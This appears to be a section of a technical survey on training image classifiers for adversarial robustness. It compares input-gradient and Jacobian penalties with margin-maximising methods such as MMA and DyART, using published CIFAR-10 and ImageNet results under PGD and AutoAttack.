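The threat model determines the norm, ℓ1 against ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 against ℓ2 attacks, but not whether to square it. An attacker with a hard limit ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖*, which leads to the plain norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, consider an attacker who may make a change v of any size at a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ). To first order, the best this attacker can do is

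max over t of [ t‖g‖* − t²/(2δ) ] = (δ/2)‖g‖*²,

which leads to the squared norm. The choice affects how training distributes its effort. The derivative of the squared norm shrinks along with the norm itself, so the penalty acts mostly on the images with the largest gradients. The plain norm keeps pushing at full strength on images whose gradient is already small.

For the plain norm, the first-order argument also suggests a value for λ, namely ε. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise

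a · L + b · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. On a ResNet-50 they set a and b to 0.5, which makes the objective half the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss. On the Swin transformer they used a = 0.8 and b = 1.2, a penalty one and a half times as heavy as that estimate implies. When they moved to a = 0.6 and b = 1.4 and trained for another 30 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 51.58% to 52.48% and clean accuracy fell from 77.78% to about 76.3%. This was the highest robust accuracy of any weight they tried, so at that point nearly a point of robustness cost a point and a half of clean accuracy.

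Published values of λ for other penalties are hard to transfer. Finlay and Oberman used 0.1 and 1 on squared norms. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, used 0.01 for most experiments but 0.0001 to 0.001 on ImageNet. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, used 0.1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but their penalty was the square root of the sum of squared Jacobian entries over all the images. A new penalty, dataset or pixel scale therefore needs a new search over λ, with clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a strong attack measured at each value.

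### Cheaper estimates

The input gradient needs one backward pass to the pixels, whatever the number of classes. The Jacobian has one row per class, so computing its Frobenius norm exactly takes ten such passes on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues replaced them with a single random projection. For each image they draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class, and use it to form a weighted sum v·z of the logits z. Differentiating this one number with respect to the pixels gives the vector vJ, and

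‖J‖_F² = C · (average of ‖vJ‖₂² over random v),

where C is the number of classes. The formula holds because the entries of v are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1/C.

The estimate is very noisy for a single image. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance divided by the square of the true value is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). With ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the typical error is up to 122%. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobians reduces the error to about 12%. On MNIST, networks trained with one projection and with the exact norm had nearly identical accuracy and Jacobian norms. The penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

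Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation altogether. They compute the input gradient g, fix its direction d = g/‖g‖₂, and penalise

( (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h )²

with a small step h, which they set to 0.01. Because d counts as a constant, the software only has to backpropagate through two ordinary evaluations of the loss. They measured a speed gain over double backpropagation of roughly 10% on MNIST networks and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks. Against ℓ∞ attacks they use d = sign(g)/√N instead, where N is the number of pixel values. The expression then approximates the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, which is another reason not to copy λ from one implementation to another.

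A finite step also picks up some curvature. To second order, the quotient inside the square is ‖g‖₂ + (h/2)·dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian of the loss. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, because a small gradient at the image is not enough for robustness. They prove that no change smaller than ε can cause an error if

( ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≥ ε,

where ℓ₀ is the loss below which the network is always correct and ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear approximation within ε. The network therefore needs a low loss, a small gradient and a nearly linear loss around the image. For deep networks they could only estimate ω(ε) from samples, so in practice the bound is a heuristic and not a certificate.

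### Early results with ReLU

In 2017, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient to defend against adversarial examples. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested a penalty of this form alongside the cross-Lipschitz penalty and their own penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. They trained small convolutional networks normally and then continued training with the penalty, which gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using it from the start.

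They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one and repeats until the predicted class changes. The table gives the average size of the change DeepFool needed, as a fraction of the image's norm. Adversarial training here means the early version from Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Training | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: change needed | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: change needed |
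|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.44% | 24.0% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.91% | 30.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the change needed to fool the network without lowering clean accuracy. The comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence for the penalty, because this version of adversarial training barely improved on no defence. Of the other two attacks, the Jacobian penalty also did best against the one-step fast gradient sign method, but the input-gradient penalty did better on MNIST against an attack that alters one pixel at a time. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not report results under PGD, so their figures show only that the penalties help against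 weak attacks.

Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Their penalty reduced the Jacobian norm of a small MNIST network from 32.9 to 1.1 while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. They found that increasing λ could typically double the change needed to cause an error before clean accuracy fell much.

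On MNIST, the penalised network also withstood both attacks better than an adversarially trained one, but that network had trained on one-step examples with perturbations of at most 0.01 of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 on the same digits. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to fool the residual network on some images even at large distances. Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned this attack carefully, so their curves may overstate the residual network's robustness.

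In a stricter comparison, Finlay and Oberman trained a 34-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 with the squared ℓ1 penalty and compared it with a network trained adversarially using seven attack steps. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two attacks that do not depend on the gradient at the image, and counted the most successful attack on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
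|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training. It gives a large gain in robustness in half the time, but adversarial training at 2/255 is more accurate than both penalised networks on clean images and at both attack sizes, so the penalty's only advantage here is speed. The ordinary network also kept 29% accuracy at 2/255, which is high for a network with no defence. AutoAttack did not yet exist, and it might lower all the figures.

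The method was fast enough for them to train on ImageNet, where they left out standard adversarial training because they considered it too slow. Training a ResNet-50 on four consumer graphics cards took about 33 hours with the squared ℓ2 penalty and 20 hours without it. They report top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class has one of the five highest logits. With λ = 1, it fell from 93.1% to 89.7% on clean images and rose from 9.8% to 47.2% against changes of size 2/255. At 8/255 it was only 4.1%, so the penalty gave almost no protection against larger changes.

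### Why ReLU gets in the way

Double backpropagation depends on how the input gradient changes when the weights change, and ReLU hides much of this information. For example, a unit might have the output φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation, w = 10, and wx + b = −0.1 at the current input. With ReLU the unit is off and its derivative with respect to x is zero, so the penalty and its derivatives with respect to w and b are also zero. Yet raising x by slightly more than 0.01 switches the unit on, and the unit's derivative jumps to 10.

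With GELU, the derivative at the same input is already about 4.2, and lowering b by 0.1 reduces it by roughly 0.8. The penalty is therefore large, and training can use its gradient to reduce it. A deep ReLU network has many such units. Each weight update switches some of them on or off, which makes the input gradient jump, and gradient descent chooses its step without accounting for these jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make the same point using Taylor's theorem. Gradient descent works because a function is nearly linear over a short step, and this may not be true of a penalty on a gradient that jumps.

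Earlier researchers had raised this concern but had not measured how much it mattered. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth activation. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the networks for three epochs, and did the same for the original ReLU network. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, once with the gradient penalty and once with three-step adversarial training. To isolate the effect of the activation, they also froze the statistics of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages over the batch.

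| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raises robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. This may be because only the gradient penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. With SiLU, the network trained with the penalty has 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 2.8 points lower robust accuracy than the adversarially trained network.

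Both methods give far lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50's 76% or so. A public ResNet-50 that another team trained adversarially, with ReLU and a different recipe, scores higher than every network in the table on both measures. A smooth activation makes the gradient penalty work on a convolutional network, but the network still loses clean accuracy.

The experiment also leaves open how well ReLU could do under better conditions. All the penalised ResNets used the same penalty weight, and a smaller one might have preserved much of the ReLU network's clean accuracy, but with less robustness. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did gain robustness on CIFAR-10. Their use of finite differences may have helped, since the estimate compares the loss at two points and so includes the effect of any unit that switches between them. Testing both estimators on the same ReLU network, over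 a range of penalty weights, would show how much of the failure comes from ReLU itself and how much from differentiating at a single point.

### Keeping the training stable

A gradient penalty is much larger at the start of training than at the end. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 norm of 3,013 for the input gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for the publicly available adversarially trained one. Multiplying 3,013 by ε = 4/255 gives 47, whereas the cross-entropy of an accurate ImageNet classifier is typically around 1. The penalty therefore dominates the objective at first.

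Plain stochastic gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so a learning rate that suits later training can ruin the network in the first few updates. Adam, an adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running average of the recent gradient sizes for that weight, which makes the steps far less sensitive to the scale of the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found both an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate extremely important. Without them, performance dropped sharply at the penalty weights needed to match adversarial training, even in networks with smooth activations. They suspect that this contributed to the disappointing results of earlier work.

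Their recipe for the Swin transformer uses AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and a batch size of 532. The learning rate starts at 10⁻⁵, rises during the first five epochs and then declines along a cosine curve. The base rate is 0.625 × 10⁻³, half that of the adversarial training recipe. The penalty weight also rises linearly over the first five epochs, so the full penalty doesn't apply while the network's gradients are still at their largest.

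### How close the penalty comes to adversarial training

The Swin transformer, which uses smooth activations by default, gave the best results on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs with each method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
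| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, and the usual checks for gradient masking found no sign of it. Adversarial training leads by 0.4 points at ε = 1/255 and by 4.5 points at 4/255. One would expect the gap to grow with ε because the penalty relies on a linear approximation. However, the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255, and one trained for a smaller ε might have a larger lead at 1/255. Under PGD with 100 steps, the gap stayed below ten points for every ε up to 32/255.

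The gap seems to come from how the two robust networks behave away from the clean images. At the clean images, the average length of the input gradient is 0.31 in both networks, and their curvature is nearly equal. Along the path of an attack, however, the gradient and the curvature grow faster in the penalised network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean images, the only points at which training penalises the gradient. Penalising the gradient at images with Gaussian noise instead, for ten further epochs, raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%.

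The adversarially trained network also has large gradients on most of the images it misclassifies, while the penalised network has small gradients on many of the images it misclassifies. The penalty therefore partly flattens the loss around images that the network gets wrong anyway. Applying the penalty only to correctly classified images might avoid this waste, but it would also exclude borderline images that the network has not yet learned to classify correctly.

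The penalty compares well with one-step adversarial training, which uses the same first-order information. If we replace the ℓ1 norm with a finite difference of step ε along the signs of the gradient, and set λ = ε, the total becomes

L(x) + ε · ( L(x + ε·s) − L(x) ) / ε = L(x + ε·s),

which is exactly the loss on a fast-gradient-sign example. In the Swin experiments, one-step training with a random start collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57 that network had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack and less than 10% under PGD with 100 steps. The network with the gradient penalty never collapsed in this way.

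On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer convolutional network trained with the penalty reached a clean accuracy of 77.74% and a robust accuracy of 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its adversarially trained counterpart reached 69.81% and 42.05%, so the penalty gave about eight points more clean accuracy and two and a half points less robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network is a weak benchmark, however, and the comparison may overstate the penalty's advantage. A larger network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 had 17 points more clean accuracy than this one and only slightly less accuracy under PGD. The penalised network's accuracy was 46.66% under a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts, seven points higher than under AutoAttack.

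### Penalising the direction of the gradient

Robust networks have input gradients that look like the image, with large values along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this as the correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength at each pixel. The correlation was about −0.44 for the ordinary Swin transformer and +0.57 for both robust ones. They then trained a network to align its gradients with the edges, without penalising gradient size, to test whether this pattern causes robustness or merely accompanies it.

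For each image, the method picks a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigns a high probability, and computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image. It also computes an edge map by squaring and adding the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The training objective rewards a small angle between the gradient and the edge map, so it constrains only the gradient's direction. After 128 epochs, the network had a clean accuracy of 76.80% and a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255. This robust accuracy is about 60% of what adversarial training achieves at nearly the same clean accuracy.

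The method is sensitive to which gradient is aligned. Aligning the gradient of the loss instead of a logit led to no training progress, even after 27 epochs. Aligning the absolute values of the logit gradient let the network meet the training objective without becoming robust. Its gradient had the right size at the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. An image-like gradient is therefore not sufficient for robustness, and the successful version probably works because it also makes the gradient smooth.

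### Newer Jacobian penalties

Two more recent penalties have not yet been tested against attacks as strong as these. Tsyganov and colleagues, whose two-to-infinity norm measures the largest change in a single logit under an ℓ2 attack, also tested their penalty on image classification, training a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They found that computing the penalty only once every few updates added almost nothing to the training time and still worked better than other Jacobian penalties.

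The penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 11.7% to 14.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.2% to 23.4% on TinyImageNet. Hoffman's Frobenius penalty gave 13.3% and 20.7%. The attack took only two steps, and it was probably weak or used a small ε, since the unpenalised networks still reached 11.7% and 20.2%. A gain of about three points under such an attack is too small to show that the first penalty would help under AutoAttack.

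Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises the Jacobian of each layer separately. For a layer whose units have the weight vectors wᵢ and the inputs zᵢ to their activations, the penalty is

Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖wᵢ‖₂²,

averaged over the layers. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. The forward pass supplies everything it needs, so there is no backward pass to the pixels and no double backpropagation. With ReLU, φ′ is either 0 or 1, and the penalty reduces to weight decay on the units that are currently active. With a smooth activation, it can also move units towards the flatter parts of φ.

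In 960 training runs, the penalty raised average test accuracy from 76.27% to 76.70%, while a penalty on the input gradient raised it to 76.36%. However, the networks were small and fully connected, and they were tested only with wrong training labels and random noise. Martnishn ran no adversarial attack and warns against extending the results to adversarial changes. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio penalised layer-wise Jacobians as a defence in 2014, but later researchers reported lower clean accuracy and only marginal gains in robustness. Penalising each layer's Jacobian restricts the network more than penalising the Jacobian of the whole network, because a large amplification in one layer can be harmless if the next layer cancels it.

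## Training for a larger margin

Penalties on the input gradient or the Jacobian move the decision boundary only indirectly. A margin regulariser estimates how far each training image lies from the boundary and penalises the images that lie too close. Each margin method needs a way to estimate this distance and to work out how it changes with the weights.

### Why a large logit margin is not enough

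A network can classify all its training images correctly and still have a tiny margin. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) considers a case with one input number and training points at −1 and 1. Any threshold between the two points classifies both correctly, but the margin reaches its maximum of 1 only when the threshold is at 0. With the threshold at 0.9, the margin is 0.1, but the cross-entropy of the score c(x − 0.9) still approaches zero as c grows.

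In 2017, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the cross-entropy finds the boundary with the largest margin when the classifier is linear and the classes are separable. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that this result does not cover deep nonlinear networks.

Rewarding a large logit margin does not solve the problem either. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds the penalty max(0, 1 − m)² to the cross-entropy, where m is the logit margin. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, and a network has the logits

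f₁(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ and f₂(x) = −x₁.

The first class is correct and has a logit of 0.2, while the second has a logit of −0.4. An ℓ∞ attacker can make both logits −0.25 by lowering x₁ by 0.15 and raising x₂ by 0.15, and no smaller change produces a tie. Doubling both logits increases the gap between them from 0.6 to 1.2, but the same attack still produces a tie.

| Quantity | Original logits | Doubled logits |
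|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.437 | 0.263 |
| Penalty on the logit margin | 0.16 | 0 |
| Margin in the ℓ∞ norm | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both terms of the objective improve, but the attacker needs the same change as before. Khazem adds a second penalty on differences between the predictions for an image and for a slightly noisy or blurred copy. The method is designed for well-calibrated confidence and resistance to ordinary image corruption, rather than resistance to adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10 it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 87.63% to 91.10% and its accuracy on corrupted images from 39.92% to 43.48%. A logit margin does imply a minimum margin in a network with a known Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes training losses that use this link.

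### The linearised margin

Elsayed and colleagues replaced the logit margin with an estimate of the margin itself. Let y be the correct class and j a rival. To reach the boundary between them, an attacker needs a change δ with f_y(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ). Replacing each logit with its first-order approximation gives

δ · (∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)) = −(f_y(x) − f_j(x)).

This is the linear case again, with the gradient difference in place of the weights, so the shortest δ that crosses the boundary has the length

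d_j(x) = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖*

for a correctly classified image. For a misclassified one, d_j is negative for at least one rival. In the two-pixel example, the gradient difference is (3, −1) with an ℓ1 norm of 4, and 0.6/4 gives the correct margin of 0.15. Doubling the logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate does not change.

Jure Sokolić and colleagues had already used a Jacobian penalty to seek larger margins, but, as Elsayed and colleagues note, it covers only ℓ2 distances. The linearised margin works for any ℓp norm. It enters a hinge loss with a target margin γ:

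max over j ≠ y of max(0, γ − d_j(x)).

A correctly classified image adds nothing to the loss if it is at least γ from every boundary; if it is closer, it adds the shortfall. A misclassified image adds γ plus its distance back to the boundary. The loss can also sum over the rival classes instead of taking the maximum. Elsayed and colleagues included all nine rival classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only the highest-scoring one on ImageNet, because including more took more computation without improving the results. The network trains faster with some cross-entropy in the objective.

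They also imposed the same loss at hidden layers, replacing x in the formula with the layer's output h. The formula then measures how far h would have to move to change the class. However, distances in a hidden layer have no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's output and halving the next layer's weights on it doubles the hidden distance without changing any prediction. At the output layer, h is the vector of logits, so the denominator is a constant and the formula reduces to the logit margin again.

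### What happens when the denominator is frozen

The denominator of d_j contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so an exact weight update requires second derivatives, which can be computed by double backpropagation. Elsayed and colleagues avoided computing them by treating the denominator as a constant during backpropagation and recomputing it at every forward pass. Training then took only 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. On MNIST, this approximation made little difference to accuracy and greatly reduced memory use.

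But the shortcut removes the protection against scaling. If a factor c multiplies both logits in the two-pixel example, the estimate is 0.6c/(4c), which does not depend on c, so its true derivative with respect to c is zero. With the denominator frozen at 4, the derivative is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Gradient descent then makes the logits larger, although this does not increase the estimated margin. More generally, training with a frozen denominator directly targets a larger logit margin but not a smaller gradient difference.

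### Results under weak and strong attacks

Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method and a version that takes repeated small steps. In the white-box tests, the attacker used the gradients of the network under attack. In the black-box tests, the adversarial examples came from another network.

On MNIST, cross-entropy and margin training both reached 99.4% clean accuracy. Under a black-box attack at ε = 0.1, the cross-entropy network kept 67% accuracy and the best margin network 90%. Imposing the margin loss at all layers worked better than at the input alone. On CIFAR-10, where all the networks had around 90% clean accuracy, the best margin network led by about 14 points under a black-box attack at the same ε. The ImageNet experiments used Inception v3, a deep convolutional network, and clean accuracy was about 78% with either loss. Margin training raised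 accuracy under the white-box one-step attack at ε = 0.1 from 33% to 44%.

The ImageNet result shows how weak the one-step attack was. An undefended network kept a third of its accuracy at ε = 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. AutoAttack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to zero at 4/255.

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) retested the loss on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. They applied it only at the input and only to the strongest rival class. At 8/255, the network's accuracy was 14.29% under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and here attacked the cross-entropy, and 0% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. Its clean accuracy was 87.35%, against 89.24% for ordinary training, so the loss reduced clean accuracy by almost two points without improving robustness.

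Gradient masking by inflated logits would explain the gap between the two attacks, because AutoAttack also includes attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits. Repeating Auto-PGD with smaller logits would test this. The retest did not cover the version with losses at hidden layers, even though its hidden-layer distances add more ways to lower the loss by rescaling.

### Differentiating through an attack

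A linear approximation at the image can miss how the network behaves closer to the boundary. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, therefore built DeepFool into the training objective. For a two-class network with a single score f, each step of this attack moves the image by

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

The length of the first step is |f|/‖∇f‖₂, the linearised margin. The sum of all the steps, Δ, is a better estimate of the margin because it corrects errors in the first approximation. Yan and colleagues wrote the whole attack as a chain of network layers that share the classifier's weights, so backpropagation can pass through every step. Doubling f does not change r, and this method also differentiates the denominator, so it does not reward larger logits.

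For correctly classified images, the penalty is exp(−c‖Δ‖/‖x‖), where c is a constant, so it is largest for images near the boundary. For misclassified images, the sign in the exponent is positive, so training pulls them towards the boundary. Yan and colleagues first tried a linear reward for larger ‖Δ‖, but a few extremely robust images dominated it, and images with small margins had too little influence.

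They fine-tuned existing networks with this penalty. The table gives clean accuracy and the average size of the change DeepFool needed, relative to the norm of the image.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy: ordinary | Clean accuracy: Deep Defense | Change needed: ordinary | Change needed: Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.02% | 99.34% | 20.5% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 79.74% | 81.70% | 2.59% | 5.32% |
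| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 89.64% | 89.96% | 4.20% | 5.58% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 69.64% | 69.66% | 0.163% | 0.243% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case, which is rare among defences. The evidence for robustness is much weaker, because the training penalty used DeepFool, which was also one of the two test attacks. The other was the one-step fast gradient sign method. At the perturbation size that reduced the small CIFAR-10 network to 50% accuracy, the same network trained without the penalty had 23.85%. Results from these two attacks don't show how the networks would fare against PGD or AutoAttack.

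In 2019, the same three researchers developed the idea into adversarial margin maximisation, which uses the adversarial change as a stand-in for the margin and aims mainly to improve accuracy on unseen data. The revised version of *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) lists that work and the loss function from Elsayed's group among the first-order methods that had not achieved strong robustness.

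### Training each image at its own boundary

Ding and colleagues found a way to enlarge the margin without second derivatives. Let x̂ be the nearest point to the image at which the network makes an error. If a weight update raises the logit margin at x̂, the network classifies that point correctly and the decision boundary moves away from the image. Training therefore only needs to lower the classification loss at x̂. This is adversarial training with a separate ε for each image, equal to its current margin. They call it max-margin adversarial training, or MMA.

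For each correctly classified image, MMA proceeds as follows:

1. Run PGD with the margin found for this image the last time as the value of ε.
2. Search along the line from the image through the PGD result for the point where the class changes.
3. If this point is closer than a maximum distance d_max, add its cross-entropy to the loss.

Misclassified images contribute their ordinary cross-entropy to the loss. Ding and colleagues also gave the clean images a third of the total weight. Without this weighting, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD no longer found good boundary points.

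They used the same reasoning to explain a weakness of adversarial training. If ε is no larger than an image's margin, reducing the worst loss within ε raises a lower bound on that margin. If ε is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. Adversarial training with ε = 24/255 on CIFAR-10 failed, with a clean accuracy of 10.90%. Raising ε gradually over the first 50 epochs brought clean accuracy to 58.36%. In a comparison using ℓ2 attacks, 37.8% of a sample of training images still had margins below 0.05 after adversarial training, against 20.4% after MMA.

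Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a simpler expression for the gradient of the margin R with respect to the weights θ, which also holds for the ℓ∞ norm:

∇_θR = ∇_θm(x̂) / ‖∇ₓm(x̂)‖*,

where m is the logit margin. A small rise in m at x̂ moves the boundary back by that rise divided by the slope of m there. Unlike the frozen linearised margin, this formula does not reward larger logits, because it evaluates m at x̂, where m is zero and stays zero under any scaling.

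DyART adds a penalty of (1/α)·exp(−αR) to the cross-entropy for each correctly classified image whose margin R is below a threshold r₀. Finding x̂ takes 20 iterations of an adapted fast adaptive boundary attack. DyART merges all the rival classes into one smoothed maximum so that the computation per iteration doesn't depend on the number of classes. The resulting boundary always lies slightly closer to the image than the true one. Training starts with a few epochs of plain cross-entropy because the penalty applies only to correctly classified images.

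The next table lists PGD results from Ding and colleagues and later AutoAttack results from Xu, Sun and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10. The networks and training recipes differ, so only results from the same test can be compared fairly.

| Training | PGD test: clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack test: clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
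| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | – | – | – | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA looked slightly better than adversarial training under PGD at 8/255 and clearly better at 16/255, but it is worse at both sizes under AutoAttack, by nine points at 8/255. Ding and colleagues had tested carefully. They combined 320 attack runs per image, including examples transferred from other networks, and checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack on 100 images.

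DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 1.5 points higher than that of adversarial training, with the same clean accuracy. Compared with TRADES, its robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher and its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher. The gains are real but small, and DyART has to run an attack on every correctly classified training image to get them. Each attack iteration takes about as much computation as a PGD step, so DyART lacks the training speed that makes a gradient penalty attractive.

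### A better estimate or a better gradient

DyART differs from the loss of Elsayed's group in several ways. Brooks and colleagues started with that loss and introduced the differences one at a time. For each network, they chose the version with the highest accuracy under Auto-PGD.

| Training of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
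| Linearised margin, hinge loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| The same after initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same with exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same with exponential loss, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Hinge loss, margin found by an attack | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The network trained with the exponential loss and λ = 1000 has the best result under Auto-PGD, but AutoAttack breaks it on almost every image. DyART is the only method in the table with real robustness, and its results under the two attacks are nearly equal. It lowers clean accuracy by 16 points here, far more than with the larger network in its original test. Brooks and colleagues left out the weight averaging used in the original recipe.

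Measuring the margin more accurately did not help by itself. The network whose hinge loss used an attack to find the boundary did worse under Auto-PGD than the one that used the linear estimate. Brooks and colleagues conclude that DyART works because its gradient of the margin is accurate, which fits the argument about frozen denominators.

Their conclusion that it helps to penalise small margins more heavily has less support. At λ = 25, the exponential loss did no better than the hinge loss, and the improvement came only at λ = 1000, which they did not try with the hinge loss. With the published settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the exponential loss also penalises small margins only slightly more heavily, giving an image on the boundary about 1.2 times the weight of an image at the threshold.

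### Minimum or average margin

A classifier has a separate margin for each image, and an update that enlarges one may shrink another. Xu, Sun and colleagues found that in a single update during adversarial training, the boundary moved towards about 29% of the images in the batch that had margins below 8/255. A regulariser therefore needs a rule for which margins to prioritise.

The classical support vector machine maximises the smallest margin in the training set. Matt Olfat and Anil Aswani argued in 2018 for maximising the average margin instead. Their bound on the error for unseen data contains a trade-off between the smallest and average margins, and they proposed adding a linear term to the objective that rewards a large average margin. In experiments with support vector machines, this term improved accuracy and robustness. The 2019 study *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* extended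 the argument to deep networks. It presents evidence that ordinary training gains accuracy by raising the smallest margin but lowers the average margin, which hurts robustness. It also proposes a regulariser for the average margin.

Neither the minimum margin nor the average margin determines robust accuracy, which is the share of images with margins above ε. Suppose one classifier has margins of 4/255 on all four images, and another has 1/255 on one image and 9/255 on the other three. The first has the larger minimum and the second has the larger average. At ε = 2/255, an attacker can fool the first classifier on none of the images and the second on one. At ε = 6/255, the attacker can fool the first on all four and the second still on only one.

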